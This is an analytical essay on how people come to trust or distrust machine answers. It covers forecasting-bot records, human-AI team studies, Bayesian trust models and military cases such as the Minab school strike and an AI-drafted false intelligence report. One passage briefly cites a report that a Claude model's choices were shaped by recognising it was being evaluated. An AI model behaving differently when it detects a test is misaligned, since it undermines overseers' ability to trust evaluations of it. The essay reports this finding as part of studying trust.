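Some answers that nobody can check today, mainly forecasts, can be scored later. The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI systems with a team of its professional forecasters since 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

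A good record applies only to the machines that earned it. The team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so someone who heard only that "bots now match professionals" and picked one at random would probably be disappointed. The larger team also did much worse than the best ten bots, which is a reason not to judge a team of machines by its size.

Relying on a track record means assuming that the unchecked cases resemble the scored ones, and with the radar aid this assumption can fail. Suppose the crew learn what a contact was only when it lands at the civil airport, and 95 per cent of these landings take place in clear conditions. The aid will be right about 96 per cent of the time on the contacts that land. But if half of the contacts that never land appear in clutter, it will be right on only 79 per cent of the contacts that never land. The record also contains no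 hostile aircraft, because they don't land at the civil airport, so it gives no evidence of how often the aid misses a threat.

Forecasting contests select their questions in a similar way. Each question, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, must have a clear answer within the season. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude from Metaculus's results. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. A bot that predicts next quarter's deliveries well may have learned to follow company announcements and market prices. That skill would be little help in predicting whether a government will go to war over an island ten years from now.

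A track record is still useful, because it is the only one of these signs based on a count of right and wrong answers. A confidence display is useful only if it is based on such a count too. To use a track record, a person needs to know what kinds of cases were counted and judge whether the present case is one of those kinds. They may be unable to check that judgement either.

### People and machines together

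If people could tell from such signs which answers to accept, a person with a machine should usually do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this by combining 370 results from earlier experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tests with different scoring. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

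Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

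Despite this average, a person and an AI together sometimes do better than either alone. They did in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where the two were about equally accurate and people saw the AI's confidence. The results in the average vary widely between experiments, and those that tested the AI alone may be unusual. The researchers who produced the average checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the figures behind it may be wrong.

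Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most when it was better at the task than they were alone. People also gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained its answers. Explanations could produce this result simply by making people accept more advice from a machine that was usually right, as they did with Theta. Combinations performed better, relative to the better partner working alone, when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. People who do only their own part don't have to decide whether each of the machine's answers is right. But the finding about dividing tasks comes from comparing different experiments, so it could reflect the kinds of task that are easy to divide.

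## Does trust grow fastest where answers can be checked quickly?

Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can see within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks it whether a government will fall before June may wait months to find out. It seems natural to expect that people will come to trust machines sooner with spreadsheets than with governments. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

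1. People's trust in a machine follows how well they have seen it perform.
2. Where checks are quick, people see more results in a day.
3. Machines are mostly right on tasks that are quick to check.
4. Nothing else builds trust faster than seeing results.
5. So trust grows fastest where people can check answers quickly.

Several works supply parts of this argument, but none sets it out in full. Lee and See list performance as one of three bases for trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes closest to the conclusion, but it discusses which AI systems people adopted first, not how far people trust them. An article on the defence news site C4ISRNET quotes the retired US general Jim Mattis, "Operations only move at the speed of trust", and recommends starting with small, practical uses of reliable AI to "get the reps".

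### Quick checks also speed up distrust

The claim that trust follows observed performance holds up fairly well. Operators of the simulated dairy lost trust in a pump when they saw it fail, and people who received feedback on a language model's answers adjusted to its reliability. But this also means that checking a machine's answers can lower trust when the machine performs badly.

Suppose two people each expect an aid to be right 80 per cent of the time, and hold this belief as firmly as if they had already seen it give 8 right answers out of 10. One of them can check 100 answers a week and the other only one. If both learn by Bayes' rule, then:

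Expected success rate = (8 + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + answers seen)

After a week, their average expectations would be:

| True accuracy of the aid | Person who checks 1 answer | Person who checks 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 94% |
| 60% | 78% | 62% |

The person who checks quickly gains 14 points of trust in the good aid and loses 18 points in the poor one, while the other person gains one point and loses two. Contrary to the argument that trust grows fastest where answers can be checked quickly, trust in a poor aid falls fastest there, because quick checks move trust toward the aid's actual reliability.

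Even if machines are mostly right on such tasks, trust rises only when the machine does better than the person expected. Someone who starts out expecting 99 right answers in 100, and holds that belief just as firmly, will expect about 95 after checking 100 answers from the good aid. If a machine has a very high reputation, quick checks will probably, and rightly, lower people's trust in it.

The advantage of quick checking also shrinks with time. The first ten answers from the good aid raise the expectation from 80 to 87.5 per cent, halfway to its true accuracy. The next 90 add only six points. A person who checks one answer a week also reaches 87.5 per cent in ten weeks, as long as nobody updates the machine during that time.

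### People who could check often don't

Getting more results per day doesn't help people who don't look at them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verify what AI produces. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 per cent of employees trusted a language model's output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Surveys are a rough guide to behaviour, and these figures don't separate quick checks from slow ones. Still, they are consistent with researchers' finding that most people given links to sources never opened them.

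Trust itself also reduces checking, as it did in the simulated dairy, and a check that takes seconds does not prevent this.

The argument that trust grows fastest where answers can be checked quickly is strongest when using an answer is enough to test it. A spreadsheet formula with a missing bracket produces an error message, and a picture of a hand with six fingers looks wrong at a glance. But only obvious faults show up this way. If a formula leaves out the last row of a column, the total still looks plausible, and the user counts it as another success.

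### Trust before the first result

The weakest premise is that seeing results builds trust faster than anything else. In their work on algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues measured how people treat a machine's advice when they know nothing about its record. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were advised that he weighed 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, which was the average of earlier participants' guesses, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

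The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 to 1, in this experiment and three similar ones:

| Task | Advice labelled as an algorithm's | Advice labelled as people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a weight, new participants | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The word "algorithm" alone raised reliance by about half. In a separate experiment, 119 researchers tried to predict the result for the task about strangers, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

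Logg and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable with algorithms where there is an external standard of accuracy, as in sports predictions. If so, being able to check an answer would affect trust even when nobody checks it, but their own results give little sign of this. In the task about strangers, the descriptions of "Julia" and "Mike" were identical apart from the pronouns, so there was presumably no real person whose opinion could settle the question. The gap there was 0.12, compared with 0.15 for a man's weight, which a scale could measure.

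This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) describe consumers as reluctant to let algorithms make medical decisions or handle tasks that seem subjective. But Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined the data from a well-known study on resistance to medical AI and found that people preferred the human only when the two had equal records. People who were told that the AI had done better preferred it, although they had not seen it treat anyone.

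A confident answer can have a similar effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People often admitted that they didn't know when they had no AI, but almost never did when they had its advice, whether they had asked for it or it simply appeared. Those with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones made people more careful, but they still declined much less often than people without AI.

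The drop in accuracy doesn't show what happens in ordinary use, since the researchers had arranged for the advice to be wrong. The jump in confidence is more informative, because people became more confident without confirming anything. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people who saw a language model's explanation beside the source document accepted more of an AI's answers, and trusted the AI more, than people who had the document alone. They also accepted more of the answers that the AI had synthesised. The paper suggests that people may take the easy answer when validating it is hard. If so, people sometimes rely on an answer more because it is hard to check.

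A defender of the argument could reply that by 2026 most of these people had presumably used a chatbot, and some of their confidence may have come from answers they had checked at home. Logg and colleagues make a related point about weather forecasts, which people accept partly because forecasting models have been in wide use for decades. This reply preserves the link between trust and results. But if people's confidence in an answer comes from results they saw in another subject, or that somebody else saw, then how quickly they can check this answer no longer explains how much they trust it.

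### What early adoption can tell us

Catalini and his co-authors offer evidence from the market. They write that the first widely adopted AI systems clustered where people "can verify outputs in seconds", such as chat, images and short pieces of code. In their model, a firm compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, and the early successes were tasks whose results cost almost nothing to verify compared with the value of the work. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, a summary for MIT's business school, gives summarising text, generating images and writing code as examples.

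*Some Simple Economics of AGI* asserts in its introduction that trust grows fastest where answers can be checked quickly, but it doesn't measure this. Some of the examples fit the claim better than others. People can tell in a second whether they like a picture. They can also judge in seconds whether a summary reads well, but to check that it is accurate they would have to read the original, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

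Even if the pattern is real, there are other explanations for it:

- The stakes are low. A bad picture costs its user a few seconds and a second attempt, while bad advice about a tumour may cost a life.
- The machines are better at these tasks. By Wei's verifier's law, developers can train a model most easily where they can score its attempts, so people may have adopted AI for code because it wrote good code.
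- The products were easier to build. The internet supplies a vast amount of text, pictures and code to train on, and a chatbot needs no sensors, robot arms or medical licence.

Each of these explanations would produce the same cluster even if users never checked anything. Telling them apart would require tasks for which they predict different results. Choosing a dog's name, for instance, has low stakes but no right answer to check. If people started using chatbots for dog names as readily as for spreadsheet formulas, low stakes would look like the better explanation.

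There is also a deeper problem with using adoption as evidence of trust. Cheap checks allow people to use a machine they don't trust. Suppose a programmer can write a function in 10 minutes or check a machine's version in one, the check always reveals a fault, and the programmer writes the function by hand if the machine's version fails. Using the machine saves time if:

Cost of a check < share of answers that are right × cost of doing the work oneself

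If a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking the machine's answer takes one, the machine is worth using when it is right more than 10 per cent of the time. If checking took six minutes, it would have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. Trust, in Lee and See's sense, requires an uncertain outcome and something to lose. A programmer who tests every function before using it faces little uncertainty and has little to lose. Heavy use of AI for quickly checked work could therefore equally well mean that people trust AI there or that they don't need to.

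Catalini and colleagues worry mainly about a later stage, when machines take on longer tasks that people can't practically verify and competition pushes firms to use the results anyway. At that stage, it matters a great deal whether people carry over the trust they formed on the easy tasks.

### Whether trust spreads from one task to another

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes two ways a driver might react when a car's adaptive cruise control fails. Researchers call trust component-specific if the driver loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if the driver also loses trust in the car's other automatic systems.

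In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people follow a moving target in a simulated drone flight while watching two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, so people did best if they judged each one separately. *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) reports that when one aid was perfect and the other unreliable, people tended to treat the pair as a unit. For example, if one aid is always right and the other is right 70 per cent of the time, someone who averages the two will expect each to be right 85 per cent of the time, which is 15 points too low for the first and 15 points too high for the second.

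People can easily confuse two aids that do the same job on the same screen, however, and the evidence on other equipment is mixed. In Muir and Moray's dairy study, distrust spread from a pump's display to the same pump's controls but not to independent parts of the plant. Researchers have mostly studied how one aid's failures damage trust in another, but it matters more for safety when a machine's successes on one task make people trust it on another.

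*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* reports a survey in which each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could raise or lower the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

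For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, barely changed how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers had to search for pairs that would change people's minds. This is good news because it means people don't treat every success as proof of general ability.

People in the survey also reacted more to wrong answers than to right ones. A program trained on the survey predicted a 46 per cent chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would hardly affect expectations about hard chemistry, while a wrong answer would lower them. If people always reasoned this way, even many right answers to easy questions would do little to raise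 their expectations of a machine on hard ones.

But when people did generalise from a success, they were sometimes badly wrong. After Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend, people expected it to solve a line of simple arithmetic, but it gave the wrong answer. It also correctly tracked where one player ended up after a series of swaps on a football team, then failed on almost the same question about another player.

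The researchers then scored eight models by how well their right and wrong answers matched what people would expect. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.57, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.47. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But the 0.013 gap is small, the expectations came from a program that imitated the survey's participants, and all eight models are now old.

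Recent work suggests that trust persists when people change tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carried their beliefs about an AI's accuracy into new tasks with it. *Assistant or Actor?* draws on research of this kind to suggest that early interactions have a disproportionate influence on what people later delegate. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a theory from marketing and e-commerce that people extend trust from familiar things to new ones, and do so more when the tasks are similar. A chatbot can make very different tasks seem similar, because it does sums and gives marital advice in the same window and the same confident prose.

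### Why many small successes can mislead

Even if trust carries over only weakly from one kind of task to another, the effect could be large where checks are quick. Suppose someone expects a chatbot's relationship advice to be right 60 per cent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if they had checked ten pieces of advice. They then check its calculations and find 97 per cent of them right. Because they know that calculation is different from advice, they give each calculation only a tenth of the weight of a piece of advice.

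| Calculations checked | Expected success rate for advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 300 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

The discount the person applied only delays the growth of their trust in the advice. After enough calculations, they trust the advice almost as much as the arithmetic, even though they have not checked any of the advice.

The person would do better to ask first whether a chatbot that calculates well also advises well. If they think there is a 50 per cent chance that its advice is as accurate as its calculations, and otherwise expect 60 per cent accuracy, their estimate for its advice is 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 60 = 78.5 per cent. Checking another thousand calculations would not change this estimate, because it would show more exactly how good the chatbot is at calculation but not whether skill at calculation goes with skill at giving advice.

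Verifier's law is a reason to put that chance well below 50 per cent, because it implies that a machine is generally best at the tasks where people can easily see it succeed. Formal tests don't remove the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic found signs that such recognition had shaped a choice made by its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

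Nobody yet knows whether people build trust the way the table assumes. In the survey of language models, participants saw only one earlier answer for each judgement, and the paper lists generalising from several answers as a topic for future research.

### Telling faster trust from better-calibrated trust

An experiment could settle much of this by varying the speed of feedback while keeping the task and the kind of aid the same, so that stakes and difficulty could not explain the result. One group would learn immediately whether each of 60 answers was right, a second would receive the same 60 results spread over six weeks, and a third would receive none. Half of each group would use an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, and the other half one that is right 60 per cent of the time. A pilot study would confirm that people initially expect an accuracy between these two levels.

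The participants would regularly estimate how often the aid is right, in per cent, so that the researchers could compare trust directly with accuracy. The two theories predict:

| | If quick checks build trust | If quick checks calibrate trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aid better than expected | Trust rises sooner with quick feedback | Trust rises sooner with quick feedback |
| Aid worse than expected | Trust still rises, or falls later | Trust falls sooner with quick feedback |

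We can tell the two theories apart only by testing the poor aid, because both predict that trust will rise when people use reliable AI for easily checked jobs. The six-week group would show whether speed itself matters. If its members end up with the same estimates as the people who saw all the results on the first day, then the number of results matters and not how soon they arrive.

In a final stage, everyone would use the aid for a new task without feedback. The researchers would set its accuracy on this task at random, regardless of its earlier accuracy, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted. If people who had quickly seen the aid succeed on the old task accepted more of its wrong answers than people who had seen no results, their trust would have carried over to a task where they had no evidence of its accuracy.

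## Military cases of misplaced trust and distrust in machine answers

Controlled experiments on trust can't be run in the middle of a war, so the evidence comes from inquiries, leaks and journalism. These nearly always concern cases that ended badly or almost did, because nobody investigates an operator who rightly follows a warning. The cases therefore can't show how often soldiers trust machines too much or too little, but they can show what a machine reported, how someone could have checked it, how long that would have taken, and why people did or didn't check.

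### Two air-defence systems

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar system, Aegis, correctly showed the aircraft climbing and recorded its civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

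Like the operator in the radar example, the crew could check the contact's height, look for it in a list of scheduled flights and call it by radio. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare two height readings on a small display, which takes seconds. One sailor looked for the flight in the schedules but missed it, perhaps because the flight was late and the ship kept a different time zone. The crew also radioed warnings and got no answer. The airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes.

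Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data. Later writers suggest another reason for the reports of a descent. The airliner's track number had changed, and its old number now belonged to a distant US Navy aircraft that was descending, so an officer who asked about the old number may have heard about the wrong plane. Iran has never accepted that the shootdown was a mistake. The passengers would have lived if the crew had followed what Aegis showed, though people sometimes cite the *Vincennes* as a case of too much faith in computers.

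The crews of US Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both people aboard. The Patriot software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that they had no good link to units with a fuller picture of the air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

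On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, says an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would report about as many false missiles as real ones. A crew that had practised mainly against simulated missiles would have had little reason to expect this.

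### Why one lucky disbelief proves little

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. The system rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

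Ground radars could have shown whether the attack was real, but only after the missiles rose above the horizon, when a large part of their flight of about half an hour would have passed. Petrov made his judgement before then. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and had doubts about it. He also said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

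These were good reasons, but the outcome is weak evidence that Petrov's judgement was good. Suppose a system gives one false warning a year, and a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. An officer who dismisses every warning without looking at it will be right about 999 times in 1,000. We would expect Petrov's single correct decision from either a careful officer or this careless one. To tell which he was, we would need to know how he would have treated a true warning, and he never received one. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles, his main reason would have led him to the wrong answer.

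Historians also disagree about how much depended on Petrov. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, a system the Israeli military was reportedly using to find targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

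An officer could have checked a name by reviewing the intelligence behind the score. Some of Abraham's sources said they instead spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They described heavy pressure to produce more targets. They also said the army had approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct.

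Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, roughly the yearly work of ten people. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Confirming that the target was a man would catch some of these errors, since the armed groups have few if any women fighters. It would not catch a militant's brother, a man with the same name, or someone who now had a militant's old phone, and the sources described all three kinds of mistake. In terms of the rule for when a check is worthwhile, this one took very little time but was also unlikely to catch an error.

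Even the 90 per cent figure is uncertain. The staff who checked the sample could compare Lavender's answers only with other intelligence, which may itself have been wrong. The figure also depends partly on how one defines membership of an armed group, for example whether it includes a police officer or a person who had helped Hamas in the past.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, stating that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the military has not published the sample or any record of how long officers spent on each name. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, since an army can require independent examination while some of its officers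 spend 20 seconds on each name.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Early reports, such as one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the death toll at at least 175. The monitoring group Airwars later identified 157 victims, 123 of them children, according to an Associated Press video on Dailymotion.

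US forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, on the news site Semafor, that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that it reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

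The recommendation would have rested on an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Years before the attack, satellite images showed walls between the school and the military area, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's report. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

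At least one US intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database.

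Several checks could have revealed the mistake. The times below are rough estimates.

| Possible check | Likely time | What reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| Search the internet for the site | Minutes | The school had a website and appeared in business listings |
| Read the analyst's note | Minutes | It was in a separate tool |
| Compare old and new satellite images | Minutes to hours | The images in use were seven years old |
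| Re-verify old intelligence when the software asks for it | Hours | Officials ignored the alerts, according to three anonymous sources |
| Request formal vetting of the intelligence | Unknown | The step was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone took it |

Almost anyone could have found out whether this building was a school, which isn't true of a pilot's intentions. The strike therefore doesn't fit the idea that people make mistakes with machines mainly when they can't check the answers.

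### Why nobody corrected the record

The usual explanation is speed, but an army can divide the checking among many reviewers. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. A single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each of the first day's targets. In one eight-hour shift, 21 reviewers could do a ten-minute search on each of 1,000 targets, which is about 167 hours of work in total.

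The planners also had much longer than a day. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had built over decades. A building doesn't move, so someone could have checked it at any time in the years before the war. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, which would have left more to check.

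A shortage of staff assigned to look for civilians may explain more. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. That is plausible, but their judgement covers the whole year, and nobody can be sure that a larger team would have noticed this one school.

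The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If this is true, the officials trusted the computer record of a target despite the software's alerts that the record was old.

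They may have learned to ignore such alerts, as people do with other false alarms. Much of the military's target data is old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of it was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. If most of the old entries were still correct, nearly every alert would have seemed needless. But following up every alert would have been worth the trouble, because a single mistake could kill a school full of children.

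Officers would not have learned from earlier strikes to be more careful. After a strike, images from above can show that a missile destroyed the building, but they are much less likely to show that it had stopped being a barracks years before, so an attack on a wrongly listed site can be counted as a success. At the pace of the Iran war, even a list that was 99.9 per cent correct would have led to about one wrong target on the first day and 13 in the first month.

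### Blaming Maven or blaming people

Two accounts of what caused the strike on a school in Iran seem to contradict each other. In March, a Semafor headline blamed humans, not AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon review, which blamed the strike partly on too much trust in AI. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) lists the review's other causes as outdated intelligence and the failure to update satellite images in time.

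Albergotti argues that people built the target list, missed the new walls in the images, and failed to find public information about the school or add it to the database. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. Much of what they told him described how targeting normally works. For instance, reviewers "would have" looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could have sent it for a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed something odd. His sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison.

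Bloomberg's account is the better evidence on what happened because it came six months later and drew on people who knew what investigators had found. It is still second-hand, and the Pentagon has not published the review. Both sets of sources may also have had interests to protect. Officers who approved targets have a reason to blame the software, while people who promote military AI have a reason to blame the officers.

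The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left the wrong entry in the database. If Maven then recommended the site and commanders approved it, the commanders over-relied on a machine's wrong answer, regardless of who caused the error. It is unclear from either account whether anyone would have checked more carefully without Maven. Skipping the images because Maven had already presented the site as a target would be automation bias. If reviewers would have skipped them anyway, Maven made little difference to this strike, except perhaps by making so many other strikes possible on the same day.

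A bombing in 1999, long before Maven, gives some support to the second possibility. US aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

Albergotti's claim that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake holds only for a system that searches outside the target database, because a system that reads only the database will repeat any errors in it. Accounts differ on how much of the targeting AI did. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

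Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened its reviews before strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. CNN's sources say officials ignored alerts before the Minab strike. If they are right, more flags will help only if somebody has the time and the duty to follow them up.

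The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Two weeks later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had put off ordering a standard review of the intelligence for months. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a human who makes the final decision can still rely entirely on a machine.

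### A false report in the usual format

In spring 2026 the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

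An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to passages of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

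Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that a chatbot had helped write it and had got the cargo wrong, so they called off the boarding. The check evidently took no longer than the last stage of the preparations, and the analyst could have made it on the first day by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest data.

The report's format helps to explain why nobody did so sooner. Commanders treated the report as accurate, and it was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. When people write such reports, the format is a reasonable sign of quality, because an analyst who has to gather the sources, state what each one supports and fill in the expected sections may well notice that the evidence is missing.

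Suppose analysts start with 100 findings, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and that writing them up exposes 15 of the wrong ones. Readers then receive 85 reports, of which 94 per cent are right. If AI does the writing and exposes none of the errors, readers receive 100 reports, of which 80 per cent are right. The share of wrong reports has more than tripled, from 6 to 20 per cent, but the reports look the same, so a reader who goes by experience will still expect 94 per cent to be right.

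The second use of AI reformatted the claim without checking it against anything, though it could easily be mistaken for a second look at the evidence. The reformatting also removed signs that might have made a reader cautious. A commander who saw a chat window with a question about a manifest and an answer about nuclear weapons would probably have asked where the answer came from.

The commanders did not know they were relying on a chatbot rather than an analyst, so even perfectly calibrated trust in chatbots would not have protected them. The Minab entry had a similar fault, because a database entry confirmed last week can look much like one that nobody has confirmed for a decade.

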